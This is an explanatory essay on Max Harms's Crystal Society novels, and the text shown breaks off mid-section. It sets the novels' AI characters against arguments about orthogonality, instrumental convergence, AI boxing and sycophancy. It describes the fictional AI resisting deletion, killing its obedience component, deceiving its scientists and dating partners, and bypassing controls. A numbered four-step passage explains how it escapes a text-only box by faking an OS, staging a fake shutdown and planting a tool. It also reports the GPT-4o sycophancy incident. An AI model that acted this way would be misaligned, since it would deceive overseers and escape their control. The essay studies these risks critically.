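# Max Harms's Crystal Society novels: an AI narrator, its divided mind and its escape from the laboratory

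## The three novels, their author and the ideas behind them

The Crystal trilogy is a series of three science fiction novels by Max Harms, a software engineer and AI researcher in the western United States: *Crystal Society* (2016), *Crystal Mentality* (2017) and *Crystal Eternity* (2017). The central figure is an android, Socrates (later Crystal), which the scientists who run it take for a single artificial mind. They are mistaken. Several separate programs share the machine, and each has one final goal, its Purpose, that it pursues above everything else. The programs regard one another as siblings. One of them, Face, narrates, and her Purpose is to understand human beings and win their esteem. ("She" follows the English blurb; Face herself denies that her kind has a gender.)

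Harms later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers argue that nobody yet knows how to give a very capable AI system the goals its makers intend. The plot draws on several arguments from MIRI and the people around it, and knowing them makes the siblings' behaviour easier to follow.

### The story

The first book, *Crystal Society*, takes place in 2039. According to its Goodreads blurb, automation has put hundreds of millions of people out of work, the rich repair their bodies with technology, and famine spreads among the poor. Bases beyond Earth serve only as trophies for governments and hiding places for extremists. Humanity made first contact with an alien species in 2023. The aliens' ship then took fourteen years to reach Earth, and it now sits in orbit while its computers broadcast warnings that humans are perverts. The aliens, whom Harms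 calls the nameless, have no mouths and no normal language.

Socrates lives in a university laboratory in Rome. The opening chapters of *Sociedad* (Harms, 2021), the licensed Spanish edition of the first book, do not name the university. In *Eternidad* (Harms, 2021), the Spanish edition of the third, a start-up screen lists a help page at "sapeinza", very probably a misspelling of Sapienza University of Rome.

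Two scientists dominate the early chapters. Sadiq Naresh, a 66-year-old from India, talks with Socrates regularly and defends it against his colleagues. Mira Gallo, an Italian whom the board has put in charge of ethics, thinks Socrates is dangerous and is ready to disconnect it. Their colleagues include Dr Yan, an expert in machine vision; Dr Slovinsky, a 26-year-old cyborg and one of the main developers of a program that links other cyborgs into a collective consciousness; Enzo Rana, who manages the android's connection to the web; and Marco, a programmer who once taught the android football.

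The team wrote the software and built the head, skin, sensors and limbs, but not the computer, which is a crystal half a metre long in the android's torso. It is far more powerful than any machine the siblings can read about online, and at first none of them knows where it came from.

Naresh has noticed that Socrates calls itself "we", Gallo wants to shut the whole system down, and the siblings realise that none of them understands people well enough to deal with either problem. So they create Face, a new sibling who will care about people. Escape looks hopeless, since they spent nineteen days paralysed after their last attempt. According to reviewers on Goodreads, the siblings then keep pretending to be a single mind while they find weaknesses in the scientists' control, and they get past a firewall to contact the outside world. The second half of the book moves from the politics inside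 the android to its schemes in the wider world, and the aliens become prominent near the end.

By the start of the second book, *Crystal Mentality* (2017), the android has left Earth. According to the Goodreads blurb, Face is fleeing the humans whose love she craves, aboard an alien ship she has hijacked. She is bound for Mars, where the colonists settled to get away from Earth's high-tech decadence and don't want to receive a robot. In one scene a human companion, Nathan Daniels, struggles to breathe under crushing gravity while the android stands over him, smiling, and offers him a hand up. Readers say that the siblings' bargaining breaks down into open war, and that Face's own mind grows so fast that she has to rethink what her goal means.

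The third book begins five days after the decisive battle of that war. The siblings had built a base on Mars from the wreck of the alien cruiser, and they fought each other for the base and the crystal that housed them. A woman named Zephyr, whom Face calls her servant and perhaps her only friend, cut the crystal off from the outside world. Then, on secret instructions from Face, she took it to the last working human base on the planet, run by the Indian government. The technicians there start it up, and Face wakes alone. Her siblings are dormant, and even the Advocate, a component that had always watched over them, is silent. But copies of two siblings, Growth and Vision, have already escaped, and the nameless are on their way back to Earth. Face expects the escaped copies to destroy everything she values, including the humans she wants to be loved by.

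Harms reveals much of the outcome in the prologue to the first book, where the narrator addresses people who live in an artificial world and do not know it. She tells them that their god is her own sister, a machine that humans made, and that her sister holds at least forty-six people whom she did not create and who were once the narrator's friends. The narrator presents the whole story as an account of how she became a god and won. If she is telling the truth, the conflict ends with at least two of the former laboratory programs holding something like divine power, and with humans living in a world that one of those programs designed. She may not be telling the truth, since she wants her listeners to defy her sister and join her, and the chapters that follow show how readily she lies to people whose esteem she wants.

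### Publication and author

Harms says he began writing in 2014. *Crystal Society* came out as an electronic text in January 2016 at the latest, since its Goodreads page carries a detailed review from 28 January 2016 and others from February and April. Its copyright line also reads 2016. A paperback followed on 27 March from CreateSpace, then Amazon's self-publishing service, according to shurain's *Review of 'Crystal Society'*, a short notice on a book-sharing site. Goodreads gives the book's first publication as 22 January 2017, but that date most likely belongs to a later edition, since it falls five days after the release of *Crystal Mentality* on 17 January 2017. The copyright line of the third book, *Crystal Eternity*, gives only the year, 2017.

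Harms gave the first book away and released it without a commercial publisher. According to its front matter, it will always be free to everyone, under a licence that lets others copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, and it will enter the public domain on 1 January 2039, the year in which the story takes place. He kept all rights to the English text of the third book, though he authorised a free Spanish translation. In 2019 a reader still mentioned paying for the second book, but by 2021 another was pointing people to a free download of all three.

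Harms is mostly self-taught and came to AI research through the rationality community, a movement that grew up around the website LessWrong and focuses on clear reasoning and the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. His author biography mentions a critical-thinking training programme he ran, his talks on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), help he gave to MIRI and his interest in Lojban, a constructed language. The front matter also includes a two-word promise that the book will contain no miracles. That promise suits rationalist fiction, a genre the same community favours, in which characters solve problems by reasoning that the reader could have followed.

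Harms has worked at MIRI since 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. He researches corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it, and has since published another novel about AI, *Red Heart*. The first Crystal novel came out before he joined MIRI, so it does not dramatise his research there, but it reflects a similar outlook. In the interview he endorses the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by his MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that a superintelligent machine built in the near future would probably kill everyone. Readers can expect the siblings to behave as that school of thought predicts because their author shares its premises, so their behaviour can illustrate its arguments vividly but is not evidence for them.

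### Goals, means and boxes

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it leads to something else. A commuter runs for a train because she wants to get home, so she will let the train go if a friend offers her a lift.

Face realizes within moments of waking that she has no built-in aversion to death. She would not mind being dead if she could still know people and be known by them, but she can't, so she has to stay alive. One sibling, Safety, wants survival as an end in itself, while the others, like Face, want it only as a means to their own goals. Naresh assures Gallo that the team has removed the wish to go on existing and that a cooperative "goal thread" (the scientists' term for a sibling) now suppresses it. He is wrong, because Safety is still running, and every other sibling would have a reason to resist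 deletion even without Safety.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a highly intelligent mind can have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine might plan better than any human and still have collecting stamps as its only goal. Harms told 80,000 Hours that the thesis is easiest to understand by contrast with the view it denies, that minds become more moral as they become more intelligent. He thinks people hold that view because the clever people they know tend to be decent, or because they themselves came to care about others more widely as they grew up. He says an AI need not develop the way a human child does.

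The siblings come close to a controlled demonstration of the thesis. They run on the same crystal, draw on the same memories and reason with similar clarity, yet one wants only to be clever, another only to perceive, and a third, Wiki, only to know facts. Gallo warns her colleagues that the machine would kill a child to learn something if its calculations favoured doing so. Neither Wiki nor Face reasons badly about this, but Wiki is pleased that Gallo has understood the siblings correctly, while Face is alarmed only by the damage to her own reputation.

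The thesis is about which goals are possible for an AI, not which goals a real one will have. Harms reports that critics now tend to grant it but call it irrelevant, because they expect engineers to build machines that care about the right things. He replies that the thesis was only meant to refute people who thought that making a machine smart would be enough. Whether engineers can choose a machine's goals is a separate question, and he believes they currently cannot.

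*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means. Harms gives the example of money, which is useful whether someone wants to grow coffee, become famous or end factory farming. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and gather resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom's 2012 paper put the argument in general terms. An agent usually cannot advance its goal if it stops existing or comes to want something else, while extra knowledge and resources help with nearly any goal.

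One reviewer of *Crystal Mentality* recognised Omohundro's list in the siblings' conduct, and the opening of the third book could also illustrate it. Face wants love, but as soon as she gets into the Indian base's computers she starts planning to build robots, recover the alien crystals that could multiply her mental capacity hundreds or thousands of times, and reach Earth. She longs to talk to Zephyr, who is standing in the server room with the crystal and arguing on her behalf, but puts it off because the technical work comes first.

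Harms considers instrumental convergence settled and could name only one researcher who doubts it, Yann LeCun. By Harms's account, LeCun expects AI systems to lack a drive for self-preservation because evolution did not shape them. Harms replies that LeCun has confused ends with means. Evolution explains why people value life for its own sake, but a machine needs no such instinct to see that it must keep running to finish a task. This answers the objection as Harms presents it, but leaves open how strong a particular system's incentive to survive would be. That depends on its goals, how far ahead it plans and what it would lose by resisting shutdown.

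*AI boxing* is the proposal to keep an AI safe by cutting off its access to the outside world. In the simplest version, the machine has no network connection and can only show text on a screen to a human operator. The usual objection is that the AI could talk the operator into releasing it. Yudkowsky tried to show this in 2002 with what he called the AI-box experiment, a role-play conducted through typed messages. One person played the AI, and the other played a gatekeeper who could release it but had said beforehand that he would not. Yudkowsky played the AI and reported that the gatekeepers in his first two games let him out. He lost some later games. He has kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot examine how he persuaded the gatekeepers. The experiment shows that a person can sometimes talk another person into opening the box, but a handful of games with volunteers is weak evidence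 of how often trained staff would give way.

The laboratory in Rome is a leaky box. The siblings can read the web, through a filter, and the scientists rely on supervision and the off switch. The third book has a much stricter one. When the technicians at the Indian base start the crystal, Face has no cameras, limbs or speakers, only a single cable that carries text to a screen. In Harms she gets out as follows:

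1. She pretends to be a damaged operating system and invents error messages, several of which recommend a tool for inspecting files.
2. She lets the technicians launch "Socrates", which is only Face under another label, and confesses through it that the android was never a single mind. She describes herself as the loving part and warns that the others threaten Earth.
3. The technicians take fright and shut "Socrates" down. This changes nothing, since the shutdown happens only on the screen, and Face goes back to playing the operating system.
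4. As they search the crystal for data, she lets them come across the recommended tool. She has written it herself. They copy it to the station's main computer and run it, and within seconds she controls the base.

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew they were deciding whether to release an AI, but these technicians never agree to release anyone, and they believe the dangerous program is off when they lose the station. The confession serves to hold their attention, and Face doesn't need them to believe it. A more stubborn gatekeeper would not have helped, because the mistake was trusting what the screen showed and running software that came out of the box.

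Face remarks in this scene that she is in a box, so to speak, and Harms plainly knew the debate about boxing, but that does not make it his reason for writing. The biography in the novels gives a wider aim, to think about the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours and help humanity prepare for it, and does not mention boxing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he mentions the idea that one could simply unplug a machine that is stuck in a computer, but only as one of many points that might trouble a listener, and he treats the core of the argument as something smaller.

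## What each part of the machine wants

The scientists in Rome meant to build one mind that cared about several things. In the opening chapter of *Crystal Society*, Naresh explains the theory to the android, Socrates. He says that no single part of the human brain contains the conscious self, and that people feel like one person only because the parts communicate so closely. Each hemisphere can think, and if the link between them is cut, each acts on its own and presumably forms its own identity. His team therefore gave Socrates several linked goal threads. Naresh expected the links, and the bottleneck of sharing one body, to fuse the threads into one self.

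The threads never fused, and a few days after her creation Face discovers part of the reason. Each thread runs its own copy of the vision software and learns to see according to its own goal, so the same scene means something different to each. Each thread also regards itself as an individual and wants to go on existing. Face asks herself how it could have been otherwise. She thinks a person's sexual desire may protect itself too, and wonders whether anyone would let a surgeon remove it for a moderate sum of money.

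The way the siblings multitask suggests that their different purposes keep them separate. Any of them can split into temporary "aspects", so Face can listen to audiobooks in Italian with two of hers while she talks to Naresh. Idle aspects merge again because they occupy the same mental space and serve the same Purpose. The siblings also share a body and much of their memory, but they want different things and don't merge. Naresh overlooked the division because his tests had shown a unified sense of self, and he took the android's "we" for a quirk of grammar. He may have been partly right, since in an emergency the siblings think together so fast that Face cannot tell whose thought is whose, and she wonders whether they are closer to one mind than he realises.

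### The siblings

The scientists built Vista, Wiki, Dream and Growth. They also built a fifth thread, Sacrifice, who wanted only to obey them. The siblings later added Safety and Face.

Sacrifice fought every action that a human had not asked for, and she kept fighting until she had no strength left, so the others killed her. The scientists found out, destroyed all the threads and built new ones, but the new siblings killed the new Sacrifice too. Gallo tells her colleagues that the team made Socrates value obedience and non-violence far more than anything else. Her description would fit a single mind that weighs all its values together, but in Socrates obedience belonged to one sibling, and the others could remove it by killing that sibling.

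Vista wants to perceive the entire universe in perfect detail and from every point of view. She would want to see a plant both as a farmer who recognises a weed and as a hunter who notices that an animal has just bitten off a leaf. Her siblings trust her to listen to Naresh while they are busy, but she becomes so interested in how well his trousers fit that she misses fourteen minutes of what he says. When he gets angry, she notices his skin changing colour and wonders how much further she could make it change. The scientists deleted her predecessor for fixating even more on details such as the lines in a marble pillar or the grain of a piece of wood.

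Wiki wants to know everything, and he is no more interested in the present than in any other time. At a staff gathering, Marco asks whether Socrates remembers him from their football lesson. Wiki starts to reply that the siblings have erased the football program because it was useless, and that they don't recall Marco's face because he isn't important. Both statements are true, and Wiki expects them to discourage Marco from wasting more of their time. Face blocks the reply and has Body apologise for being bad with faces. Marco then offers to fetch Dr Yan to adjust the android's perception. This horrifies Vista, who is less than a day old and knows what happened to the last Vista.

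Dream wants to be clever. He would avoid answering "four" if someone asked him to add two and two, and he has little interest in using his inventions or showing them off. Soon after Face's creation, Wiki wants to ask Naresh where the crystal came from. Dream, who has the most strength then, refuses because he sees nothing clever in asking a question when you want the answer. Wiki asks whether the great dreamer can't work out how this one fact could lead to a hundred new patterns. Dream can't refuse the challenge without looking stupid, so he concedes. He puts Wiki to sleep for an hour, asks Naresh the question himself and threatens to punish anyone who sells Wiki the answer.

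Growth wants to become stronger in every respect. When the siblings list their goals for Gallo, they describe him as an interest in developing skills and leave out that he also wants reputation and physical resources. He has studied a lot of economics, and he supplies most of an argument that Body makes to the scientists, taken from David Ricardo, that two parties gain by trading even when one is better at everything. When he learns that the siblings have relied on Body to decode speech, he immediately starts English lessons made for small children, and he soon boasts to Face that he can recognise the word "man".

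Safety wants to survive. An earlier generation of siblings created him because they all needed to stay alive, whatever else they wanted. His caution got them killed, because one of the scientists noticed that Body was avoiding danger, and the diagnostic that followed revealed that Sacrifice was missing. When American soldiers arrive to guard the laboratory, the current Safety sees their guns and makes Face an offer. He will reward her if she persuades the soldiers that Body is worth protecting, and he will use his strength against her if she provokes them into attacking it.

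When Gallo is about to disconnect the android, the siblings start planning to claim that they repaired themselves to save the humans some work. Then one of them asks how far humans trust claims of altruism, and nobody knows. Growth says this is why he has been proposing a new sibling, and the majority agrees. As soon as the new sibling, Face, wakes, the others lend her enough strength to control Body. She cannot yet tell a mouth from an eye, and one sibling soon complains that she is an investment and no use in the present crisis.

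### Why they all want to survive and get out

Survival is a final goal only for Safety. The other siblings have more particular reasons to survive than keeping the android running, as Vista's deletion shows. The night before Face wakes, the scientists remove Vista so that they can install a modified version in the morning. She knows this but still begs and fights. Body later explains to Naresh that Vista wanted to do the perceiving herself, so a successor's perceptions were no substitute. The other siblings watch her go without emotion, because a new Vista will do the same work for them and they do not want to risk their own lives for the old one.

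This makes the argument for instrumental convergence more precise. Wiki wants to know the facts himself, Dream wants to be the clever one, and Growth wants to be stronger. Face needs people to adore her and needs to know that they do. Because each goal is about the sibling that has it, each sibling has a strong reason to avoid deletion and no reason to care about anyone else's survival for its own sake. An agent that only wanted facts recorded somewhere might let a better archivist replace it. The siblings cooperate because the scientists could destroy them all.

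Their reasons for wanting freedom also differ. Vista wants to stand up and feel the arms of three unusually muscular students, and the others tell her to wait until the humans give Body permission to move. Face meets a different restriction when Naresh mentions that Gallo posts on Tapestry, a social network. The site asks for an email address, but the android can only fetch documents from the web, not send anything. Wiki has known about this restriction for some time and would like to understand it, but it doesn't trouble him much because he can already read a great deal. Face cares far more, because if she could write to people, she could question them directly without competing with her siblings for control of Body. She presents the problem to Dream as a riddle, which he can want to solve without caring about Gallo or email.

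Wanting survival as a means can also produce different behaviour from wanting it as an end. Face wants to survive largely so that she can have friends, while Safety would give up a friend to avoid a small danger. When the soldiers arrive, Face has Body say that it is relieved to see them. Safety is terrified, because the scientists might take relief as evidence that the android wants to live. Face judges the risk worth taking because she expects the soldiers to see a frightened person who needs protection, and their captain, Zephyr, smiles.

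### What Face's goal rewards

Face wants to know what it is like to be human, and she wants the esteem of every human alive. In her first moments she imagines people loving her, fearing her, holding her sacred and thinking about her as much as she thinks about them. Her goal doesn't require them to be happy or to have true beliefs about her. Even fear counts towards it, as long as they also adore her.

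Her early failures come from ignorance, which more experience can correct. Words such as "friend" and "fun" baffle her, so she studies human bodies instead, mostly by watching pornography. She then asks Marco, in a flat voice in a crowded room, whether he would prefer a kiss or oral sex. The scientists explain that pornography does not represent human sexuality, and she wonders what else on the web misrepresents people.

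As Face learns more about people, she also gets better at misleading them. During a mathematics lesson, she searches the web for information about Gallo, and Naresh tells her to concentrate. Wiki wants to explain that dividing their attention does not hurt them as it would a human, and that the mathematics is beyond them. He argues that otherwise Naresh will think he can solve the problem by making them pay attention. Face overrules him. She has noticed that Naresh enjoys teaching and dislikes being taught, and she wants him to see Socrates as his star pupil. Body apologises and promises to try not to get distracted. The apology protects Face's standing with Naresh but leaves him with a false belief about the machine he is studying.

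Face later does something similar on a much larger scale. David Thomas, a reader writing on Goodreads, says that soon after the siblings defeat the web filter, she sets up dozens of dating-app profiles and conducts relationships through them. When her partners want to speak to her or see her on video, she hires actors to play the part.

This plan is an efficient way to pursue Face's goal. A romantic partner is likely to tell her things that an acquaintance would keep private, and to think about her when they are not talking. She can follow four or five audiobooks at once, so she is well equipped to keep up many conversations, and the actors supply the human face and voice she lacks. But even on her own terms, the plan has a problem, because her partners have fallen for invented people. If she wants to be known, she has to count each invented person as herself, since otherwise the affection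 goes to someone who doesn't exist.

Thomas thinks that Face's only aim is to make people feel fulfilled, and he calls her misguided rather than evil. Her Purpose suggests a less generous reading. A man who feels fulfilled will think warmly of the woman he believes he is dating, so Face has a reason to make him happy whether or not his happiness matters to her. If he would be better off leaving her, she would try to keep him if she wanted his esteem, even though someone who cared about him would encourage him to go. Caring about people for their own sake is the Purpose of a different sibling, Heart.

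Face's siblings created her only to protect them from the scientists, but they gave her a love of human esteem because none of them cared enough about people to do the job properly. She distinguishes this Purpose from her metapurpose, the reason the others created her. Inside the laboratory the two aims mostly coincide, since all the siblings are safer if Naresh likes Socrates. Once Face can reach the outside world, the affection of a stranger on a dating app counts just as much to her, though it does little to protect her siblings. Every deceived partner and hired actor might also start asking questions.

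One Goodreads reviewer, writing in June 2021, thought the siblings had designed Face badly. The reviewer suggested they could have made a temporary helper who had to keep persuading them to let it continue, or made Face care about intelligent life in general, since they live in a world with aliens. Her lack of this wider concern shows almost at once. When Naresh first talks to the siblings about the aliens, Face ignores what he says and studies his eye movements.

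A sensible person who asked for a machine that people hold in esteem would probably want that esteem to last once people knew the truth. Face's partners would presumably withdraw theirs if they learned who had been writing to them. Being liked seems a reasonable thing to ask for because it is ordinarily some evidence that a person is kind, honest or good company. Face aims directly at being liked, which she can often achieve more easily without those qualities.

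Readers of the second book say that Face rethinks her goal, and the prologue gives some idea of where she ends up. She is frustrated at knowing so little about her listeners and wants them to know her, so both halves of the original Purpose remain. But she also says that her separation from forty-six lost friends burns her soul, although in the first chapter she tells the reader that her kind does not feel sadness as humans do. She may have become attached to particular people, and she may also have learned which words move an audience.

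### Machines trained on approval

Companies that build chatbots face a related problem. They train a model to give answers that people rate highly. People often like to be told they are right, so this training can produce a model that flatters them, which researchers call sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

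Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who dealt with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the flattery that did the harm, and Naresh is in a similar position when he smiles at his star pupil.

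Face even builds something like the tools used in this training. She keeps files on everyone she meets, writes programs to imitate them, and uses statistical models to choose the words that sound best. The important difference is that she does all this for one explicit goal, which she can state within moments of waking. Nobody writes such a goal into a chatbot. Training strengthens whatever happened to produce the approved answers, which could be a desire to please, a habit of agreeing or something with no simple name.

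Harms makes a similar point about trained models in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers keep hitting the machine with what he calls a "reinforcement learning hammer" until it behaves as they expect, which tells them very little about what is driving it. He grants that interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, has made some progress, but says that for the most part nobody knows why a model gives one answer and not another. An engineer who could open up Face would find her Purpose stated there, whereas one who opens up a model that flatters its users has to infer its goals from its behaviour and from partial evidence about its workings.

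In the same interview, Harms describes a difficulty that arises earlier. Even if developers could give a machine exactly the goal they chose, he says, they would not know which goal to choose, because philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is good without settling it. Face's story illustrates this difficulty better, because the siblings can install whatever goal they like in Face and still end up with a sibling whose interests differ from theirs.

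From her first minutes, Face wants to be in every person's life, and the dating profiles are a small step toward that. Harms also mentions a possibility she would find attractive, which is that chatbots may soon be able to have a personal connection with a large share of humanity. No one has ever had this, he says, since even the most charismatic person cannot hold a billion separate conversations. At present each conversation with a chatbot feels like meeting a new being, because the copies do not share their memories, but he can imagine a competitor that remembers all its users and connects what it learns about them. He does not claim to know what that would do to society.

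### Smaller minds and human feelings

A reader called Ajam gave up on the first book about a sixth of the way through. He complained on Goodreads that Harms explains a thinking machine by filling it with smaller thinking machines, which avoids the problem he is supposed to be solving. Philosophers call this the homunculus problem, after the Latin for "little man". If someone explains sight by saying that a little man in the head watches a screen, they still have to explain how the little man sees. Putting another little man inside his head would only repeat the problem.

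Harms knows the problem and jokes about it in the first chapter. To convince Gallo that the android, Socrates, has cured itself, Dream compares its thoughts to a pack of dogs and its goals to several handlers shouting different orders. Dream says Socrates has now put one chief handler in charge. Face sees that this explains nothing, because the conflict between the goals has moved inside the chief handler's head. Naresh nods along, and Face supposes that Naresh's own mind feels unified to him, so he pictures a handler who feels the same way.

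The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that a theory of the mind can include little men if each is stupider than the whole. A theorist can then break them down into even stupider ones, until the parts are so simple that a machine could do their work. Body meets this standard in one respect, because it turns sounds into concepts and concepts into speech without being a person. The siblings do not meet it. Face, for example, can plan, lie, remember and hold a conversation, and splitting herself into aspects only produces several duller versions of the same mind. Ajam's complaint is therefore fair if the novel is read as an account of how intelligence arises.

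But most of the story concerns how several agents with incompatible goals can run one body without destroying it. An economist can explain a company's bad decision by describing what each department wants, without explaining how the employees' brains work. The reviewer from June 2021 read the book in a similar way. He or she had seen little value in internal family systems, a therapy that treats a person as a collection of parts, but found the siblings convincing as a metaphor, though not as a predictive model. For instance, a person in whom Face was strong would pay close attention to what others thought.

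Other readers find the siblings too human. Christopher Galias nearly gave up on the book a quarter of the way in for this reason, though he said the story might be able to explain it. A reviewer named Max enjoyed the siblings' interactions but suspected they were too relatable to be realistic. Hadas Sloin, a neuroscientist, disagrees and finds the siblings foreign enough to be believable and familiar enough to identify with. Max Savenkov also finds them human enough to understand, but never forgets that they aren't human.

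The story does have an explanation. Face says her makers designed her to imitate human thought, and she is telling her story to humans whose admiration she wants. She also enjoys picturing her siblings as people. She imagines Vista as a naked woman because pornography has made nakedness her default. Vista asks why and calls the whole scene irrelevant. Another sibling might have told the story very differently, and the June 2021 reviewer guessed that Vista's version would be "unhinged".

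This does not excuse everything. Vista's interest in Naresh's changing colour and Wiki's reply to Marco follow directly from their Purposes. Few people would behave that way, or introduce a colleague as Face introduces the elderly Dr Bolyai, by placing him in the third percentile for attractiveness. Dream's revenge on Wiki is harder to defend. He loses an argument, resents it and spends a great deal of strength getting even, and Face calls his attitude irrational. Dream says he simply doesn't like finding out he is wrong. A mind that wanted only to be clever might also punish a rival, but it would do so to discourage future challenges.

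## How the parts share one body

Dream could take revenge on Wiki because he had enough strength to spend on it. Strength is the siblings' internal currency, and they use it to settle many of their quarrels over what Body does. The threads were supposed to fuse, but they started trading instead. A Goodreads reviewer called the currency unintentional in June 2021, presumably because the scientists never designed it.

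### Earning and spending strength

When one sibling helps the others, they feed it strength in gratitude, according to Grace, another Goodreads reviewer. They can also agree on a reward in advance, as Safety does when he wants Face to win over the American soldiers. Face is new and has earned nothing, so she starts on borrowed strength, which makes her almost literally an investment, as one sibling called her.

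Grace also describes how the siblings use strength. A sibling can spend it on favours from the others, or to have Body act at once without consulting anyone. It can also spend strength to force another sibling to sleep for a while, as Dream does to Wiki. Siblings also threaten to use strength against each other, as Safety does with Face and Dream does with anyone who might sell Wiki his answer.

Unless a sibling uses strength to act faster, the siblings confer before Body speaks or moves. In the early chapters, they sometimes settle disagreements by argument, as when Wiki shames Dream over the question about the crystal, and sometimes by majority, as when they decide to create Face. But Dream had been able to delay the question only because he had the most strength. Resisting also uses up strength, as Sacrifice found, so a sibling who wants to last has to leave most decisions unopposed.

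In January 2016, a Goodreads reviewer compared the system to some theories of mental fatigue. In one well-known theory, self-control draws on a limited store, so someone who has just resisted a plate of biscuits has less willpower left for a dull puzzle. Later experiments have cast doubt on that theory. Strength also works differently, because when Face gives Dream strength in return for a favour, Dream gains what she loses, whereas the energy a tired person loses doesn't go to anyone else.

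### An invented example

The numbers in this example are not from the novels. Suppose Face wants Body to do A and would spend up to 8 units of strength to get it. Wiki and Safety want Body to do B, and would spend up to 3 and 2 units respectively. If each sibling has one vote, B wins by two votes to one, although A matters more to Face than B matters to the other two together.

If the siblings now bid, Face offers 6, and Wiki and Safety would pay at most 5 between them, so Body does A. Suppose Face's payment is split equally between the siblings who give way. Face gains 8 and pays 6, Wiki loses 3 and receives 3, and Safety loses 2 and receives 3. Nobody is worse off than if B had won without any payment.

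The payment also affects the next decision. If all three began with 10 units, Face now has 4 and the others have 13 each. The next day she wants Body to do C and would bid 7 for it, but she has only 4. Wiki prefers D, which is worth 5 to him, so he bids 5 and wins even though she cares more. His 5 units then go to her, which leaves her with 9 and able to compete again. The scheme lets a sibling get its way when it cares a great deal, but not every time, because one that has just spent heavily may have too little left to win something else it badly wants.

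Paying also discourages exaggeration. If the siblings just asked one another how much they cared, Face could overstate her interest, which she is good at. A bid costs her something, so she has a reason not to bid more than A is worth to her. But if the siblings who give way receive the payment, Dream could claim that he wanted B as well, just to collect a share. This bluff is harder because the siblings know one another's Purposes. Wiki, for example, would have trouble convincing the others that he cared how Body's skin looked.

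Bidding also rewards siblings who can act together. Suppose A is worth only 4 to Face, while B is worth 5 to the other two combined. B is now the better choice by the siblings' own valuations, but neither of the two would bid as much as 4 alone, and each would like the other to contribute more. If they can't agree on how to split the bid, Face wins with 3.5. Siblings therefore have a reason to form alliances even if they don't like each other.

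### Votes that can be saved

The economist Alessandra Casella worked out a simpler method in *Storable Votes* (2005). She had in mind European institutions, where the same members meet repeatedly. A committee makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, and each member receives a new vote at every meeting. Members can use each vote at once or save it, and they can cast as many saved votes as they like on a later decision. The side with more votes wins. Members save votes on matters they care little about and use them on the ones they care about most. Casella found that this usually leaves the group better off on average than ordinary voting, and that the gain is more reliable when the committee is larger or has more decisions ahead of it. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (2006), Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey tested the method with volunteers, who did not follow the theory's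 best strategies closely but still got nearly all the predicted benefit.

Face could also win the first decision in the example under this method. If she had sat out two earlier decisions, she would have three votes to cast against one each from Wiki and Safety. The difference is that her three votes would then disappear, and her opponents would gain nothing for losing. At the next meeting everyone receives one new vote, whether or not they have helped anyone. Members can't sell a vote, lend it to a newcomer or use it to put a colleague to sleep.

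The free vote would have made a great difference to Sacrifice. By opposing everything, she would have lost nearly every decision, but she would still have had a new vote on the next one. Under the siblings' system she had to earn influence from the others, and she ran out of it because she wanted only to obey the scientists and had almost nothing to offer siblings who wanted other things.

Face, by contrast, starts with nothing and gains influence, because the siblings' safety depends more and more on what people think of Socrates, and only she is much good at judging that. Each time they need her to handle Naresh or Gallo, they have a reason to pay her. The system gives influence to whichever sibling can solve the current problem, who may not be the one whose goal the makers would have chosen.

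### Minsky's society

The siblings call themselves the society, according to Grace. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had used the word in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which described the mind as a large collection of agents. In his account, each agent does something so simple that it needs no thought, and intelligence comes from the way the agents are connected. The book had already led to one novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), a thriller by Minsky and the science fiction writer Harry Harrison about a brilliant hacker who builds the first AI with a humanlike mind. Harrison had suggested that a story might bring Minsky's ideas to more people. He drafted the action, and Minsky supplied the technical material.

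Minsky's agents also compete. In his example of a child playing with blocks, one agent wants to build a tower and another wants to knock it down. Both work under a larger agent responsible for play. If their conflict lasts too long, the play agent loses control and the child goes off to eat or sleep. Minsky called this the principle of non-compromise: the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. Unlike the builder and the wrecker, one sibling can pay another to give way. The siblings also have no manager above them that would lose its place if they kept arguing.

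The two societies are closer in how one part gets its way by exploiting another. Minsky once kept himself working when he was bored and sleepy by imagining that a rival professor was about to solve the same problem. The part of him that wanted to work could not directly switch off sleep, but it could stir up anger, which kept him awake. Face does much the same when she turns the email problem into a riddle for Dream. Unlike Minsky's agents, which exploit one another without knowing the plan they serve, Face understands what she is doing. She can model Dream's motives and might exploit them again for a different purpose.

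### When a group has a single goal

Naresh expected the threads to become one self. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows what it would take for them to at least behave like one. The theorem concerns agents with utility functions, which give every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A Very Literary Wiki, a site of short notes on books, describes the siblings as separate minds, each with its own utility function.

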